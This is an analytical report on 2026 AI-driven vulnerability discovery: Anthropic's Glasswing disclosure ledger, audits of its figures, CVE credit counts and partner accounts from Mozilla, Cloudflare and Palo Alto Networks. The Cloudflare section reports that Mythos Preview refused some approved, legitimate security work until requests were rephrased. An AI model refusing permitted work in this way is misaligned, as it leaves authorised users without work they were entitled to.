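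The incentive probably has more influence on which numbers the companies choose to publish. A total of flaws can only rise with each scan. A rate, such as the share of reported flaws that customers repaired within a month, can look bad, and the October announcement included no such rate for partners. Outsiders able to check a total have sometimes had trouble doing so. In a September audit, VulnCheck could not reconcile Anthropic's public list with the company's claim that makers had fixed 421 findings.

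In his June post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist and writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called it "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The partners' results might show whether he is right, but Anthropic has withheld them.

Anthropic says disclosure rules delay the detail. By custom, a finder publishes a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after the patch if the patch comes sooner. Anthropic argued in May that the public record therefore lags behind what models can do, and that describing partners' findings would put users at risk. It offered examples and totals in the meantime, and said it would provide "much more detail" once most users had the patches.

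Anthropic has good reason to keep the flaws themselves secret, especially as several maintainers have asked it to slow down and many flaws stay unpatched for a while. But that doesn't justify withholding everything else. Without helping attackers, Anthropic could have published how many partners answered the survey, what "verified" meant, how the flaws divided by severity, and how many each anonymous respondent had fixed.

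The delay should also have ended for the early finds. Even a flaw that a partner discovered on 22 May and patched on the last day of the 90-day period would have been due for publication by about 3 October. Anthropic's announcement came three days later and gave only another total for the flaws partners had found. Anthropic has done better with its own open-source finds. According to its *About this dashboard*, it publishes a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the text, before revealing the finding. Anyone can later recompute the hash to check whether the text has changed. Partners could do the same while keeping each flaw secret until its patch is released.

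However, they have little reason to. The 90-day custom puts pressure on a software maker when an outsider has found the flaw. Most Glasswing partners were finding flaws in their own software, and a company that does this often has no outsider to set a deadline and can patch the flaw without telling anyone.

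## Anthropic's disclosure ledger: from finding to fix

Glasswing's members have published little about individual flaws, but Anthropic keeps a public record of the open-source flaws that its own models found. A dashboard gives running totals for each step from a model's first report to a patch. The disclosure ledger has an entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported to a maintainer or plans to report. Both are good evidence of what a restricted-release model can find when its developer runs it, but only indirect evidence of what verified users find.

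### How a finding moves through the ledger

Claude produces a candidate, which may be a crash or only a hypothesis about a weakness. Usually Anthropic passes it to one of the six outside security firms, which checks it and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic sends some candidates to maintainers without this check, often because the maintainers asked for everything.

At first a ledger entry shows only a date and the hash of a document that contains the project's name, the flaw's location, a description and the steps to reproduce it. Once the maintainer has the report, the entry also shows a status and severity ratings. The project and the type of flaw appear when the disclosure period ends. The usual status for a reported finding is "disclosed", even though the public may know nothing about the flaw. Coopersmith (2026) explained to a security mailing list, in *Anthropic's coordinated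 vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, that the term means the maintainer has been told.

A hash proves only that Anthropic had written the text by the day it published the hash. Anthropic (2026) warns on the dashboard that an entry's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash was published. An outsider who wants to confirm an early date needs an old copy of the ledger.

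### From candidates to patches

The table gives the totals for three dates. The May figures come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), and the November figures come from the dashboard. Most of the August figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), an audit by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data.

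| Step | 22 May | 26 August | 2 November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 1,900 | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 4,576 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 (from ledger entries) | 5,087 |
| Patched, on the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| "Fixed", in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

The ledger itself grew from 2,736 entries in August to 7,349 in November.

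From May to August, Claude produced about 33 new candidates a day and the firms reviewed 32, so the number without an outside review stayed near 21,100. From late August to early November, Claude produced about 174 a day and the firms reviewed 20, and the number without an outside review reached 31,590 by 2 November.

Reporting is also slow. Of the 6,009 findings that the firms had confirmed by November, Anthropic had reported only 1,862 to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 will never need a report, because someone had already fixed the flaw or the finding duplicated another. But Anthropic writes that many confirmed bugs are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

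The remaining 3,225 reports, 63% of the total, went directly to maintainers. These are candidate findings and, according to the dashboard, may include false positives. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) is therefore wrong to describe the ledger's 5,276 active entries as validated vulnerabilities.

### One dataset, two very different rates

Anthropic's headline rate is 94.2% and VulnCheck's is under 1%. Both are correct, but they have different numerators and denominators.

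| Rate on 2 November | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True-positive rate | 6,009 confirmed ÷ 6,376 reviewed | 94.2% |
| Ledger fixes per candidate | 217 ÷ 37,966 | 0.6% |
| Ledger fixes per ledger entry | 217 ÷ 7,349 | 3.0% |
| Ledger fixes per reported finding | 217 ÷ 5,087 | 4.3% |
| Dashboard patches per candidate | 629 ÷ 37,966 | 1.7% |
| Dashboard patches per reported finding | 629 ÷ 5,087 | 12.4% |

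The 94.2% rate covers the 17% of candidates that a firm has reviewed. It includes real bugs that were already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because an attacker couldn't normally reach the code. Such reports count toward the rate even if the maintainer rejects them. The rate also excludes findings Anthropic sent directly, so it is a poor guide to what maintainers receive. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected more than half of the unreviewed reports he had assessed by early November.

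The 0.6% figure is a poor measure of repair because Anthropic had not yet told anyone about roughly 33,000 of the candidates. The 12.4% figure is better, but it includes reports that maintainers had received only days earlier.

Following the early reports is a fairer test. Anthropic had sent 1,596 by 22 May, and most of them had probably not led to a patch 164 days later. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws in that group, which is very unlikely, 61% of those flaws would still have been unpatched. Some of the reports may since have turned out to be duplicates, and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without notice. If a quarter of the reports were duplicates, the unpatched share would still be at least 47%.

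### More confirmations than reviews

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the dashboard's totals for 26 August and 2 November. Between those dates, the number of reviewed candidates rose by 1,368 but the number of confirmed ones rose by 1,433, which looks impossible. The number the firms had rejected fell from 432 to 367, so at least 65 rejections had disappeared.

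The firms may have reversed some verdicts, and Anthropic warns that a firm can mark a finding wrongly. Or Anthropic may have dropped some rejected candidates from the reviewed total when it cleaned up its records. In its notes on the November update, Anthropic says it stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. But it mentions this change only for the totals of all reports to maintainers, direct reports and acknowledgements, not for reviews or confirmations.

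The effect on the true-positive rate is small but not trivial. If the 432 rejections had stood and every new candidate had been real, the rate would have been 93.2%. From May to August the firms confirmed 91.7% of the candidates they reviewed. If they had confirmed the same share afterwards, the overall rate would have stayed at its August level of 91.4%. The rise to 94.2% is therefore weak evidence that Claude's reports improved. This casts little doubt on the broader result that the firms judged more than nine in ten of the candidates they reviewed to be real.

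### How severe the flaws are

Claude tends to rate its findings as more severe than maintainers do. Garrity's September audit compared the findings that both had rated, and Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. Maintainers must therefore have downgraded at least 44% of the findings that Claude rated high or critical. Garrity didn't give the number of findings, but it was probably in the low hundreds at most, because a maintainer's rating usually comes from a published advisory.

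The dashboard's comparison with the outside firms is more favorable to Claude. Claude and the firms chose the same one of four severity levels for 88.0% of 1,868 findings. Claude rated 1,430 of these high or critical, and the firms agreed on that rating for 1,373 (96%). In May, the firms had agreed for only 69% of the flaws they confirmed as real.

Better ratings might explain part of that jump, but selection probably explains more. The comparison covers only findings in the ledger, and Anthropic reports the high and critical ones first. A finding that a firm downgrades from high to low is likely to wait in the queue and never enter the comparison. Even in this favourable sample, the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings.

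Anthropic attributes the gap to project-specific rules that maintainers often apply and that Claude cannot see when it rates a flaw. This is plausible, and it is a reason to trust the maintainers, who know how people use their software. In its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic says it will generally defer to the maintainer when they disagree on severity. Garrity suspects that Claude makes a generic judgment without expert instructions, but he cannot check because the ledger omits the component scores behind each rating.

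### What VulnCheck's audits found

Garrity (2026) first audited the ledger less than three weeks after Anthropic launched it. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reported 27 fixed entries and no changes since the launch. Ten unpublished findings had already passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline, and another 168 would reach it within 30 days. The ledger also lacked CVE-2026-4747, the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had presented as an example of what Mythos Preview could do. Anthropic has since added that flaw and linked to many more CVE records.

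By September the ledger listed 202 entries as fixed, across 113 projects. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. He also found that Anthropic's lists disagreed. The main ledger contained 82 CVEs, while the separate CVE list contained 70. For GitHub advisories, the counts were 77 and 49.

The dashboard and the ledger differ most on fixes. In September the dashboard counted 421 patches and the ledger 202. According to the November audit, only 15 more fixes had appeared since then, while the dashboard's total had risen by 208, to 629. One likely reason is the 45-day wait between a patch and the release of technical details. Garrity could count the projects behind the fixed entries, so those entries were evidently already public. A patched flaw may therefore keep the status "disclosed" during the wait.

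The wait cannot explain the whole gap. It should have ended by about 10 October for the 421 patches the dashboard counted in August, but on 2 November the ledger still listed only 217 entries as fixed. Anthropic was probably late in updating around 200 entries, unless it had granted many extensions. The dashboard's 629 is the better estimate of repairs, although outsiders can check only those disclosed in the ledger.

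The November audit was harsher, and less reliable in places. It counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. Garrity said the duplicates were what he had warned about in September, that other people would find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. But Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as an entry that describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the 1,654 are not evidence that outsiders found the bugs first.

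On 8 October, Anthropic said it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unverified reports in bulk, according to EconoTimes. By 2 November, the dashboard showed 3,225 direct reports. If both figures cover the same reports, the count fell by about 1,700, which is close to the number of new duplicates. Most of those duplicates would already have reached maintainers, so volunteers would have spent time reading about the same bug twice.

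VulnCheck's 4.4% duplicate rate is a share of all 37,966 candidates, but Anthropic marks duplicates only in the ledger, where they make up 22.5% of entries. The rate would probably be lower for findings that a firm had reviewed.

Withdrawn entries are similarly ambiguous. Anthropic withdraws an entry when it retracts the finding or learns that others already knew of the issue, but also when it edits the details, because the edit produces a new hash and a new entry. This may be why a flaw in the publishing software Ghost has one identifier in Garrity's June audit and another on the November dashboard.

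Garrity also reported an apparent bug that inflates the number of disclosed entries. The filter shows 5,087, but he counted 4,866. The filter probably includes fixed flaws, since Anthropic had disclosed those to maintainers too. The ledger has 217 fixed entries, close to the difference of 221.

VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject. Both of Garrity's earlier audits end by inviting readers to try the company's exploit and vulnerability data, which is more attractive if long lists of unexploited flaws look unimportant. Some of his language, such as "staggering failure", goes further than his evidence. But he works from public entries that anyone can count for themselves, and Anthropic's later statements support his complaint about missed deadlines.

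### Anthropic's explanations

Poireault asked Anthropic about the November audit and had not received an answer when his article appeared on 11 November. Anthropic does not seem to have replied to Garrity by name, but it has published explanations for most of what he criticized.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. The 90-day period had barely begun, some maintainers fixed flaws without an advisory, and the reports were reaching people who already had too much work. The first reason no longer applies to the early reports. The second still applies because Anthropic uses Claude to search for unannounced patches and may miss some. The third looks the strongest. Anthropic also wrote that a severe flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only patched flaws, so it leaves out the slow cases that were still open in late May.

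The company also says that human review limits its pace. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes it as "bottlenecked on our human capacity". Anthropic now lets projects skip that review, and according to its *OSS Scanner* (2026), enrolled projects receive the models' reports as soon as a scan finishes. The service is for maintainers who can already keep up with verified reports of severe flaws. It will shorten Anthropic's queue, but maintainers will have to do the checking that the firms did before.

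Some of the remaining confusion arises because Anthropic updates the ledger in batches. It left the ledger unchanged from May until late August, then updated it in early October and early November. On 30 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still cited the totals from 2 November.

### Shorter deadlines from 2027

In Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, the company shortened its 90-day deadline and its 45-day wait after a patch for reports it sends from 1 January 2027:

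- Severe flaws (high or critical) get 30 days, and all others 45.
- Technical details follow 30 days after a patch.
- If a maintainer doesn't respond, Anthropic will aim to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

A maintainer who is making progress can still ask for 14 more days. The target for flaws that attackers are already using remains seven days.

Anthropic reasons that a second model is now more likely to find the same flaw, so keeping it secret for long protects users less than it used to. In the same announcement, it admitted that some severe flaws had passed the 90-day deadline without being published. It gave their maintainers another 30 days and didn't say how many flaws were affected.

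The new deadlines could mean that more flaws are published before they are patched, because few of the flaws reported by May had patches in November. Anthropic limits this risk by excluding findings that no person has reviewed, which make up most of its reports so far, and by promising to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many findings. Maintainers may also work faster when a deadline is closer. If Anthropic updates the ledger often enough, readers should be able to tell by the middle of 2027 whether they do.

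### No equivalent from OpenAI

OpenAI doesn't appear to publish anything comparable. The kernel flaws it announced in August have no hashes or individual entries, so outsiders cannot track how many the makers have fixed. Garrity wrote in June that Anthropic was "just the first organization doing it publicly enough to examine". Outsiders can find the ledger's errors and missed deadlines because Anthropic published enough detail, and the lack of comparable records from OpenAI is not evidence that its reports lead to more fixes.

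## CVE records: counting vulnerabilities credited to AI

AI developers do not control the CVE catalogue, so the number of CVEs credited to AI is a check on their own totals. By 9 November 2026, VulnCheck had attributed 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published that year and far fewer than the 129,000 flaws in Anthropic's October survey. Much of the gap comes from the way CVE records work. The records also almost never show whether the finder had verified access.

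### Who assigns the numbers

The CVE Program authorizes organizations called CVE Numbering Authorities to assign CVE numbers. There were 543 in late August, according to *Never Emitted* (Syed, 2026). Many are software makers that number the flaws in their own products.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require anyone who wants a CVE number to first ask the authority whose scope best fits the product, usually the product's maker. If a flaw is already public and the maker refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the program can have another authority assign the number. MITRE (2026), the nonprofit that serves as the program's secretariat, writes that it typically assigns the number itself when the maker isn't an authority.

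AI developers have little say over CVE records. Anthropic became a CVE numbering authority on 28 July, according to Forkast (2026), but only for its own software. When Claude finds a flaw in someone else's product, the maker usually decides whether to issue a CVE and what the record contains. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which AI companies could, after a 72-hour wait, assign CVE numbers to flaws in products whose makers aren't authorities. The trial's requirements cover evidence, human validation and suggested fixes, but not credits.

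### The credits field

Each entry in a record's credits field has free text and an optional type. The types in the CVE Program's record format include "finder", "reporter" and "tool", which is for "names of tools used in vulnerability discovery or identification". An AI model fits best under "tool", but a CVE numbering authority can also list it as the finder or mention it beside a person's name. In the list VulnCheck published in April, the Firefox credits name seven people "using Claude from Anthropic". The credit for the wolfSSL certificate flaw reads "Nicholas Carlini from Anthropic", so a search for "Claude" would miss it.

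Authorities may leave the credits field empty, and the rules forbid them to credit anyone in the description instead. A record without credits therefore does not identify the finder, although an advisory it links to might.

Syed checked 4,889 records from the summer of 2026 and found credits in 46.9% of them. The credits field was empty in all 438 records from Microsoft, all 416 from the Linux kernel project and all 570 from GitHub. GitHub collects credits and shows them on its advisory pages, but it doesn't copy them into the CVE record. Syed describes the period both as 1 June to 14 August and as two weeks. Two weeks is more likely, because the CVE program was publishing about 300 CVEs a day in 2026.

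*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, also found that fewer than half of official records name a finder. Matching the study's roughly 176,000 CVEs with makers' advisories, bug bounty programs and code changes raised the share with a named finder to 73.0%.

The Linux kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman wrote that most authorities don't fill in credits, partly because of "the amount of squabbling that ensues" when someone tries. He was replying to Syed's *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records* (2026), a post on a security mailing list. Credits that are filled in can also be lost later, because the US National Vulnerability Database, from which most security tools take their data, has no field for them. None of the 43 credited records that Syed traced there still had its credit.

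Counting AI credits in CVE records can miss flaws found with AI. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in July and attributed the surge to AI, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). A search of the credits field for AI would probably have found none of those flaws.

### VulnCheck's count

For his first count, in April, Garrity searched every CVE record for the word "Anthropic" and found 75. In 35 of them, the flaw was in one of Anthropic's own tools or in software that connects to those tools. The other 40 credited Anthropic's staff or people working with them. Of those 40, 28 were for flaws in Firefox, nine in wolfSSL, and one each in the web server NGINX, the operating system FreeBSD and the encryption library OpenSSL.

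Garrity could link only the FreeBSD flaw to Glasswing by name. That CVE was published on 26 March, 12 days before the program began, and its credit lists Carlini, who works for Anthropic. None of the 40 credits lists a Glasswing partner as the finder.

Garrity has kept a list since 17 April. To make up for the empty credits, he also searches GitHub advisories, Linux kernel commits and Anthropic's ledger, and he reads advisories by hand to catch flaws that the searches miss. The list had 300 CVEs in late September and 442 on 9 November, so it grew about twice as fast between those dates as it had from April to late September. The Hacker News reported that 39 of the first 300 were critical, 141 high, 81 medium and 18 low. The other 21 presumably had no rating.

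Garrity's count is careful but incomplete. On 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard reported 230 CVEs for findings in the ledger and listed about 95 of them. Anthropic withheld the rest because their disclosure periods had not ended or their records were not yet public. If Garrity's list included none of those roughly 135 CVEs, adding them would bring his total to about 577, or 0.6% of the year's CVEs.

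Anthropic's list omits 29 of Garrity's original 40 CVEs, including all 28 in Firefox, so it evidently doesn't cover everything Anthropic's staff have found. This probably explains part of the difference between VulnCheck's 442 CVEs and the ledger's 217 fixes.

### Other developers and security companies

No one seems to have published a similar count for OpenAI. The other available figures come from the finders themselves and cover different things.

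| Finder | What the figure covers | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | CVEs in all products, counted by VulnCheck | 442 |
| AISLE | CVEs in OpenSSL up to January 2026 | 15 |
| Mandiant, part of Google | CVEs from an internal tool over ten months | 12 |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | Flaws in its first published batch, in 2025 | 20 |
| Google's Chrome team | Security fixes in two releases | 1,072 |

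*AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage in which AISLE, a company that sells AI-based tools for finding vulnerabilities, took credit for 13 of the 14 OpenSSL CVEs numbered for 2025. The figure is impressive because OpenSSL is among the most closely studied programs in the world. AISLE found these vulnerabilities before any verified access program existed. Its published CVEs are also the test cases for *HoF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI vulnerability finders.

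The Mandiant tool had produced tens of thousands of findings and 12 CVEs, with a dozen more CVEs on the way, according to Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*. The figures for the Chrome fixes and for the Big Sleep batch, described in iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*, are totals of flaws and don't show how many have a CVE that credits AI.

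*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) compared claims about AI's effects with the whole CVE catalogue of more than 300,000 records. Epoch AI (2026) avoided the problem of deciding which CVEs to credit to AI by counting all severe CVEs from 21 large organizations. That count jumped after April, but Epoch AI warned that growing interest in looking for bugs might explain part of the rise.

### Why the counts are too low

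The largest omission from CVE records is flaws that companies find in their own code. The rules bar an authority from numbering a flaw that nobody intends to publish, and advise against numbering one in a product that was never publicly available. Many of the flaws that Mandiant's tool finds are probably in this category, since Google used it on a company's stolen private code. Ken Williams of Broadcom told a CVE Program (2026) forum in July that AI tools were also finding flaws in code that had not yet gone into production. A company can fix these flaws before any customer has the software.

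Most flaws in online services also have no CVE record. When a provider fixes its own servers, customers have nothing to install, so there is less reason to publish one. Numbering authorities may still assign CVE IDs to these flaws, and the record format has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services.

These omissions appear to be large. Glasswing's partners reported 129,000 vulnerabilities, more than all the CVEs published worldwide by early November. Even if every one of those CVEs had come from a Glasswing partner, at least 35,000 of the reported vulnerabilities would not have had a CVE.

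Missing credits matter less. If Garrity had relied on the credits field alone, and Anthropic's finds were as likely to be credited as others, the true number would be about 940, or 1% of the year's CVEs. His other sources must already have included some of the uncredited finds, so the correction should be smaller.

Some fixes also never get a CVE, because maintainers release them without an advisory or publish one only on GitHub. The ledger's findings have 503 GitHub advisories but 230 CVEs, so roughly 270 or more advisories seem to have no CVE.

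### Why the counts are too high

A credit that mentions AI or has the type "tool" doesn't show how much of the work the AI did. "Using Claude" could describe a model that found the flaw alone, or a researcher who suspected a function and asked a model to check it. Companies can also share credit for a flaw. The April entry for OpenSSL names two AISLE researchers and one from Anthropic, so adding the two companies' totals would count that flaw twice.

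One finding can also have several CVEs. CVE rules call for one number per flaw that a maker can fix separately, and a single number when products share the vulnerable code. Yet four findings on Anthropic's list have two CVEs each. One, in FreeBSD, seems to combine two separate bugs, so two numbers are reasonable. The titles of two others, in wolfSSL and the industrial communications library open62541, each describe only one bug. The effect on the count is small, since the list has about 95 CVEs for about 91 findings.

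The credits to Anthropic's own staff are a bigger problem for judging verified access, because approved users did not find those flaws. The same is true of the Chrome flaws that OpenAI's researchers found. Also, 30 of the 40 CVEs in the April count came out before Glasswing began, and Garrity's list presumably still includes them.

The count of 442 probably misses most flaws that approved users found. A tester with Red Team Access who reports a flaw would normally be credited under their own name or their employer's, and the rules don't require a mention of Claude. The count is therefore a fair estimate of Anthropic's own public finds but little evidence of what the programs' members found.

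### Restricted or public model?

The credits field has no dedicated place for a model's version or for the terms on which someone used it. An authority could write "Claude Mythos Preview" in the free text, but the credits in VulnCheck's April list mention only "Claude" or "Anthropic". Anthropic's dashboard combines vulnerabilities found by Mythos Preview with those found by its other models and has no filter to separate them.

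Publication dates don't show which model found a flaw either. A CVE from June could describe a flaw that a public model found in March. The flaws published in February could have come from a public model or from an early version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was using on open-source software before the launch.

For example, when the number of flaws fixed in Chrome first rose, SecurityWeek noted that it was unclear which model had found them, because Google had access to Mythos as well as its own tools. Google later said it had used a system built on its own model, Gemini, SecurityWeek reported. That statement doesn't show whether the system used a public version of Gemini or one that Google restricts.

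The restricted models did not necessarily find the serious flaws. Lbath and colleagues concluded that by October 2025, before the restricted-release models of 2026, AI agents could already find, validate and patch vulnerabilities in real software without human help. AISLE found its OpenSSL vulnerabilities in the same period.

### The exploited share

Attackers have used two of the 442 CVEs, or 0.45%. One is in Ghost, a program for publishing websites, and let anyone read the site's database without logging in. The other is in Rejetto HTTP File Server, a program for sharing files, and let an attacker forge a login session.

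According to The Next Web, VulnCheck's report on the first half of 2026 found that attackers had exploited 1.3% of the vulnerabilities found by AI, the same rate as for all others. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) also reported no difference between the two groups. The exploited share of Anthropic's 442 CVEs is about a third of 1.3%, but two exploited CVEs are too few to show that the rates differ. At 1.3%, about six of the 442 would have been exploited, and there would be a 7% chance of seeing two or fewer.

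The comparison is also biased because some vulnerabilities get a CVE after defenders catch someone using them, and these count as exploited from the first day. Flaws that a model finds in a routine scan are rarely in this group. The exploited share should therefore be lower for flaws found by AI, even if attackers treat them like any other published flaw. The affected products also differ, and many of Anthropic's CVEs are recent, so attackers have had less time to use them.

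A low share could be good news, because software makers may have fixed the flaws before attackers found them. Garrity took this view in July, saying that frontier models were more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, 2026).

The best example comes from outside the verified access programs. In 2025 Google's threat intelligence staff and its AI tool Big Sleep identified a critical flaw in the database engine SQLite, CVE-2025-6965, that only attackers knew about. Google Cloud wrote that the attackers were about to use it and that Google "actually cut it off beforehand". The Record's *Google says 'Big Sleep' AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* attributes the account to Google, which has not published its evidence of the attackers'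 plans. If the account is right, finding the flaw was a real success even though no exploitation was recorded.

The other explanation is that attackers had no use for most of the flaws. The Hacker News similarly concluded from VulnCheck's figures that not every flaw AI finds is necessarily exploitable. The makeup of Anthropic's list supports this. Four programs account for 44 of its roughly 95 CVEs: wolfSSL, the office suite LibreOffice, the remote desktop software FreeRDP and the network analyser Wireshark. To use most of the LibreOffice flaws, an attacker would have to persuade someone to open a specially made file. The two flaws that attackers used were in programs often run on servers open to the internet, where an attacker doesn't need the victim to do anything.

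However, attackers have not ignored AI-found flaws in general. *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, an article by the security company Securin, reports that 37 different public exploits appeared for one NGINX flaw in little more than a week, and that several Windows flaws had public exploits within eight days. A public exploit isn't an attack, but it shows that someone thought the flaw was worth writing an exploit for.

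The flaws' limited usefulness to attackers probably explains more of the 442 than timely fixes do. Lbath and colleagues cite earlier research showing that companies can take more than six months to install a client software patch on 90% of their computers. Attackers who wanted to use these flaws would in many cases have had months to do so on unpatched machines. The Firefox flaws are an exception because browsers usually update themselves, so their fixes may well have arrived in time.

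## Reports from participating companies and open-source maintainers

CVE records rarely show whether an approved user found a flaw, but several approved users have described their work. Mozilla, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks each published an account of their work with a restricted-release model, and Microsoft and Oracle have commented on their own patch releases. These companies say they are finding more flaws or finding them faster, and three of them have released many more fixes than usual. Open-source maintainers have far fewer people to fix flaws. The best-documented open-source case is curl, where Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability.

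### Mozilla

In *The zero-days are numbered*, an announcement of 21 April, Mozilla reported that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had identified. It compared this with the 22 flaws it fixed in Firefox 148 after a scan with the public model Claude Opus 4.6.

Mozilla explained the count two weeks later in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). It rated 180 of the flaws high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that normal use, such as opening a web page, can trigger the flaw. Mozilla's engineers generally judge this by how the browser crashes, without writing an exploit, and assume that an attacker could exploit certain memory errors with enough effort. Even a high-rated flaw is usually not enough to take over a computer, because Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a process with few permissions, and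 an attacker has to combine several flaws to get out. The number of workable attacks that Mozilla prevented is therefore probably much smaller than 271.

The figure is still better evidence than most of the developers' totals because it counts repairs, which means Mozilla's engineers had to accept each report and change the code. Mozilla also opened 12 of its bug reports to the public months earlier than it normally would, so outsiders can judge at least a few of them. One describes a mistake in how Firefox lays out tables. A web page can make a table cell stretch over several rows, and Firefox capped the number of rows to fit in 16 bits of memory, which can hold values up to 65,535. Setting the number to zero, which has a special meaning, got around the cap, so a table with more than 65,535 rows overflowed the space. Mozilla's fuzzers, programs that feed the browser random input to make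 it crash, had missed this for years.

Mozilla had tried older models such as GPT-4 on its code, but they raised too many false alarms to be useful at scale. The newer approach depends on a harness, software that gives a model its tasks and tools. Mozilla uses the harness to tell the model that a certain part of the code contains a bug and to instruct it to find the bug and write a test that triggers it. The model can run the test, so it can discard suspected bugs that it can't reproduce. Mozilla runs many copies at once, each searching one file, and the rest of its system removes duplicates and tracks each bug until a fix is released.

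Mozilla built this on its existing fuzzing system and had it working with Opus 4.6 before trying Mythos Preview. Companies without such a system are unlikely to get the same result within weeks. The comparison with Firefox 148 involves a new harness as well as a new model, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the model.

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, up from between 20 and 30 a month in 2025. Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found 111 itself. It attributed roughly a third of the 111 to Mythos Preview, a third to other models and a third to techniques such as fuzzing.

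CVE counts greatly understate one of the best results from a restricted-release model, because Mozilla groups the bugs it finds internally. For Firefox 150, it put 316 of these bugs, including the 271, under three CVE numbers.

More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes, and others tested them or managed the releases. Mozilla warned other teams that they might need to "reprioritize everything else" to do the same.

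### Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a network that protects and delivers websites. Anthropic published Cloudflare's best-known result, 2,000 bugs found in Cloudflare's most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) came out four days earlier and covers more than 50 of the company's code repositories, but it doesn't give the total number of bugs found.

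Anthropic added that Cloudflare's team considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic published neither rate, so this is the team's opinion, though the team had dealt with both kinds of report.

Cloudflare described its method in more detail than its results. A single agent working through 100,000 lines of code can usefully cover perhaps a tenth of a percent of it before its memory fills up. Cloudflare therefore has one agent map the code and divide the search into narrow tasks. About 50 agents then work at once, each looking for one type of attack in one place. A separate agent tries to disprove each finding and can't report any of its own. Others merge duplicates and check whether an attacker's input could reach each flaw from outside. Cloudflare considers this last check the most important, because a flaw that nobody can reach poses little danger.

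The number of findings must fall at each of these stages, and Anthropic didn't say at which one Cloudflare counted its 2,000 bugs. The difference could be large because Cloudflare deliberately sets its harness to over-report. Cloudflare also wrote that models asked to find bugs produce far more tentative findings than solid ones. Mythos Preview did better because it often supplied a working demonstration of the flaw.

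Cloudflare also reported that Mythos Preview sometimes refused legitimate work, even though it lacked the extra safeguards on public models. It declined to research one project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment. In another case it confirmed several serious memory bugs but refused to write a demonstration exploit until someone rephrased the request. Approval for a restricted-release model therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will complete legitimate work.

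Cloudflare said it had triaged and validated every vulnerability from this work and fixed those that needed fixing. It didn't say how many needed fixing or how long the fixes took.

### Larger patch releases

Anthropic wrote in May that "patched software is being rolled out much more quickly" and gave Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft and Oracle as examples. The examples mostly show larger releases rather than quicker ones.

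Palo Alto Networks' *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the security company published 26 CVEs covering 75 separate issues on 13 May. It normally publishes fewer than five CVEs a month. Its own staff did the scanning and validation, and AI models accounted for most of the findings for the first time. The company had patches ready for every product that customers run themselves. It began testing Mythos Preview on 7 April, so if it found these flaws after that date, it fixed them all within about five weeks, one of the few signs of fast repair in these accounts.

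The rise may not last, because the company was reporting on its first full scan of more than 130 products, which would turn up mistakes from many years at once. It had also used Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and found that the models differed enough that a thorough search needed several. The 26 CVEs therefore came from two access programs and a public model combined. The guide also recommends several of the company's products and a paid service for dealing with AI-driven attacks.

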